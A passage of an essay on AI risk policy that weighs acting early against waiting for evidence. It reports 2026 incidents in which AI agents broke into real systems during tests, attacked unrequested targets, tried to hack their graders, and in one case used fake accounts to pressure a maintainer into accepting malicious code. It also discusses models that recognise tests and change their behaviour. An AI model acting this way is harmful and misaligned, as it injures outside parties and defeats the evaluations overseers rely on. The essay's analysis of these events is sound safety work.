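This is a fair account of why alignment researchers had little to work with in 2023. But governments could have used the time to train inspectors, agree on how to report incidents or secure hospital computers, for example, none of which requires a dangerous model to study. Slowing down has also become harder since then, as Collingridge would have predicted, because it would now disappoint far more customers and investors.

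The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI systems are improving quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly, a problem it calls the "evidence dilemma". Bengio chaired the report, more than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU nominated its advisory panel. According to One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma*, nobody can always wait for perfect evidence, but acting without enough of it carries its own risks.

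Collingridge's dilemma would arise even for a technology that changed slowly, but the evidence dilemma adds the problem that the technology changes faster than researchers can study it. Suppose researchers need 18 months to study a model thoroughly, and companies release a much more capable one every six months. When the study comes out, the model it describes will be three generations old. Waiting another year would produce better evidence about old models, but researchers would understand the newest ones no better than before.

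### Smoke and fire alarms

Even a visible sign of danger helps only if people agree that it is one. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students sat together, nobody reported it in five of the eight groups. Of the students who each sat with two actors pretending not to care, only 10% reported it.

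*There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) uses this experiment to explain what a fire alarm is for. Smoke from under a door is stronger evidence of fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false or drills. But everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. Yudkowsky argues that AGI would have no equivalent. There might be plenty of warning signs, but people would always be able to dispute them. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, many concluded that chess had been easier than it looked.

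Yudkowsky also doubted that experts would know when AGI was close. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he produced one. AI forecasts were also unstable. In one survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years, but researchers who were asked about every occupation instead said 121 years. A plan to start work when AGI is ten years away is not much use if nobody can tell when that is.

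The stories about Wright and Fermi are hand-picked, and Minsky's 1970 forecast erred in the opposite direction. The stories show that leading experts can miss a breakthrough shortly before it happens, but not how often they do. Yudkowsky's argument about alarms has held up better, but only in part. The fear of looking foolish had clearly weakened by 2026. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was among those who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by AI company employees. But people still dispute the warning signs. President Trump, for example, has talked of a hoax.

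A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. On this view, people could pick a somewhat arbitrary sign beforehand and rehearse their response to it. If-then commitments come close to this, because people agree on the response before the sign appears.

### The case for waiting

People who prefer to wait generally think that q is high. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing better AI methods, developing products, and deciding to use them. AI affects society only as products spread, which they expect to take decades. A model that misreads X-rays should therefore harm patients in a few hospitals before a thousand hospitals use it, and regulators can step in while the damage is small.

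That reasoning works for harm that comes from using a product, but less well for harm that starts inside a developer's own computers, because a new model can do damage before anyone has adopted it. In 2026, several models attacked outsiders in this way during tests.

Early rules can also be hard to undo. Congress ordered a warning label for saccharin in 1977 and did not lift the requirement until 2000. The label was a mistake that did little harm, but a licensing system for AI would create officials, consultants and licensed companies with reasons to defend it. Some lost benefits are permanent as well, because patients can die during even a short delay to medical research. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

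The cost of the safeguard should include all of this. If the difficulty of repealing a rule raises its cost from 10 to 15, waiting becomes the better choice once q, the chance that a real disaster would not happen before the research is finished, exceeds 25% instead of 51%. An expiry date has the opposite effect. Suppose the safeguard costs 1 a year for ten years, and research will settle within three years whether the danger is real. Starting now and stopping if the danger is imaginary has an expected cost of 3.14, so waiting is better only if q exceeds 85%. Lawmakers who want to act early therefore have a good reason to put an expiry date on what they pass, though it cannot undo harm the rule has already caused, such as a patient's death.

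### The incidents of 2026

The events of 2026 are a partial test of whether trouble with AI appears early. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software grading their work.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and in September added a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty setup had connected them to it. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports a similar case in August, after an error by Meta's testing partner. In September *The Indian Express* reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

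The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different kind of incident. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safety filters to see what they could do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 attempts at one cybersecurity challenge. In ten of them, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those ten to its Mythos 5 model, which made 43 of the attempts. That is about one in five, compared with one in 79 for the other models combined. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm.

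Investigators found some of these events much sooner than others. On 28 July, AISI's security team spotted unusual data leaving its systems, and it contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it. Anthropic did not find its fourth incident, which took place in January, until August, because its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the relevant ones. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The evidence had existed for about seven months before anyone saw it, even though Anthropic takes the danger more seriously than most companies.

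In *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*, Simmons (2026) reports security specialists' view that organisations need better control over what their systems can reach. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) accepts that its operational security failed, but also faults the models for motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. AISI likewise blamed both its own test design and the model. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes its admission that "our evaluation design choices" had to some degree enabled the behaviour. The two explanations are compatible, because better access controls would have prevented the attacks without changing how the models behave when those controls fail.

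People who favour waiting can point out that the failures came early, hurt nobody as far as anyone knows, and led to repairs. AISI, for instance, no longer gives models internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests. Amodei sees the Hugging Face attack as a warning that is too easy to dismiss because it did little damage. In September 2026 he wrote that he feared a similar but more capable group of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. By September 2027 it should be clearer whether AI has advanced as fast as he feared.

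### What the incidents reveal about extinction

The incidents are good evidence that capable models will sometimes attack people without authorisation, and that competent organisations sometimes fail to contain them. A few years earlier, both claims rested largely on argument. But the models in the Anthropic and AISI cases were trying to finish a task, and nothing in the published accounts suggests they planned to gain lasting power. None of the incidents shows that an AI could keep people from regaining control, let alone kill everyone.

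A rough calculation shows how far this evidence might move someone. In the earlier example, extinction requires four independent steps, each with a 50% chance, so the overall chance is 6.25%. One of those steps is that models behave in dangerous ways nobody intended. If the incidents raised its chance to 90%, the total would rise substantially, to about 11%. But a person who started at one in a million because they doubted the other three steps would still be below two in a million.

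This helps to explain why the same events alarmed some people and barely affected others. It also means that "there is no evidence" now describes the sceptics' position poorly. They can more accurately say that the evidence so far concerns the easier steps.

### When a model suspects a test

Tests provide weaker evidence if a model can tell it is being tested. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that some models can distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour to match.

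Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and a test exposes a dangerous model 80% of the time and never flags a safe one. A clean result lowers the chance of danger to about 1%. Now suppose a dangerous model would recognise 90% of tests and behave well in them. The test would then expose it only 8% of the time, and a clean result would lower the chance of danger only to about 4.6%. Years of clean results could therefore provide almost no evidence of safety, and nobody could tell this from the results.

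A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its bad behaviour harder to interpret. A model that attacks a target it believes to be imaginary may be doing nothing worse than someone who shoots people in a video game. For AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this excuse in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by rerunning the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise, but its grounds for thinking so were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. AISI (2026) adds that such failures matter outside testing too, because people increasingly leave models to do long tasks unsupervised.

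Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right here, since a model that accepts a bad reason to think its victims are imaginary could do the same outside a test. The advice doesn't help testers interpret good behaviour. Newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were in a test, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or the models' suspicion that they were being tested explains the improvement. If the experts who ran the tests can't tell which it is, a regulator who reads only the scores is unlikely to be able to.

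### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Barrett had argued in September that if Amodei believed in slowing down, he should slow his own company without waiting for governments.

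In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives an estimate from his group, the AI Futures Project, which models how fast AI might advance. Its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, so the next model will start late but benefit from whatever the researchers learn in the meantime.

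The delay gives engineers the full six weeks to secure the weights before training starts, but it gives everyone else only two or three more days to notice and respond to any danger. Those extra days add almost nothing to q.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving later models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, well short of the year or two that Amodei had hoped to gain. Lifland's estimates are broadly similar, but they also come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they are not independent support.

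Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the company has offered to slow to 85 when it ought to stop. Sceptics doubt that there is a canyon nearby, but the comparison is fair about speed, since slowing down helps only if the driver can then stop within the distance he can see. Lifland would also stop, and use the pause to seek an agreement with China, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. Amodei still rejects a pause. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

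The July statement by AI company employees suggests preparing for a possible slowdown, which both sides could accept. Its signatories think society may need "the option to buy time", and observe that the technical and legal tools for slowing AI development across the industry do not exist yet. If those tools take two years to build, even a clear warning one year ahead is too late. Preparation can therefore raise q. In the example at the start, suppose that spending 1 on preparation would raise q from 40% to 80%. Without preparation, waiting has an expected loss of about 12, so acting now for 10 is better. With preparation, the expected loss from waiting falls to about 5, including the 1 spent on preparation, so waiting is better.
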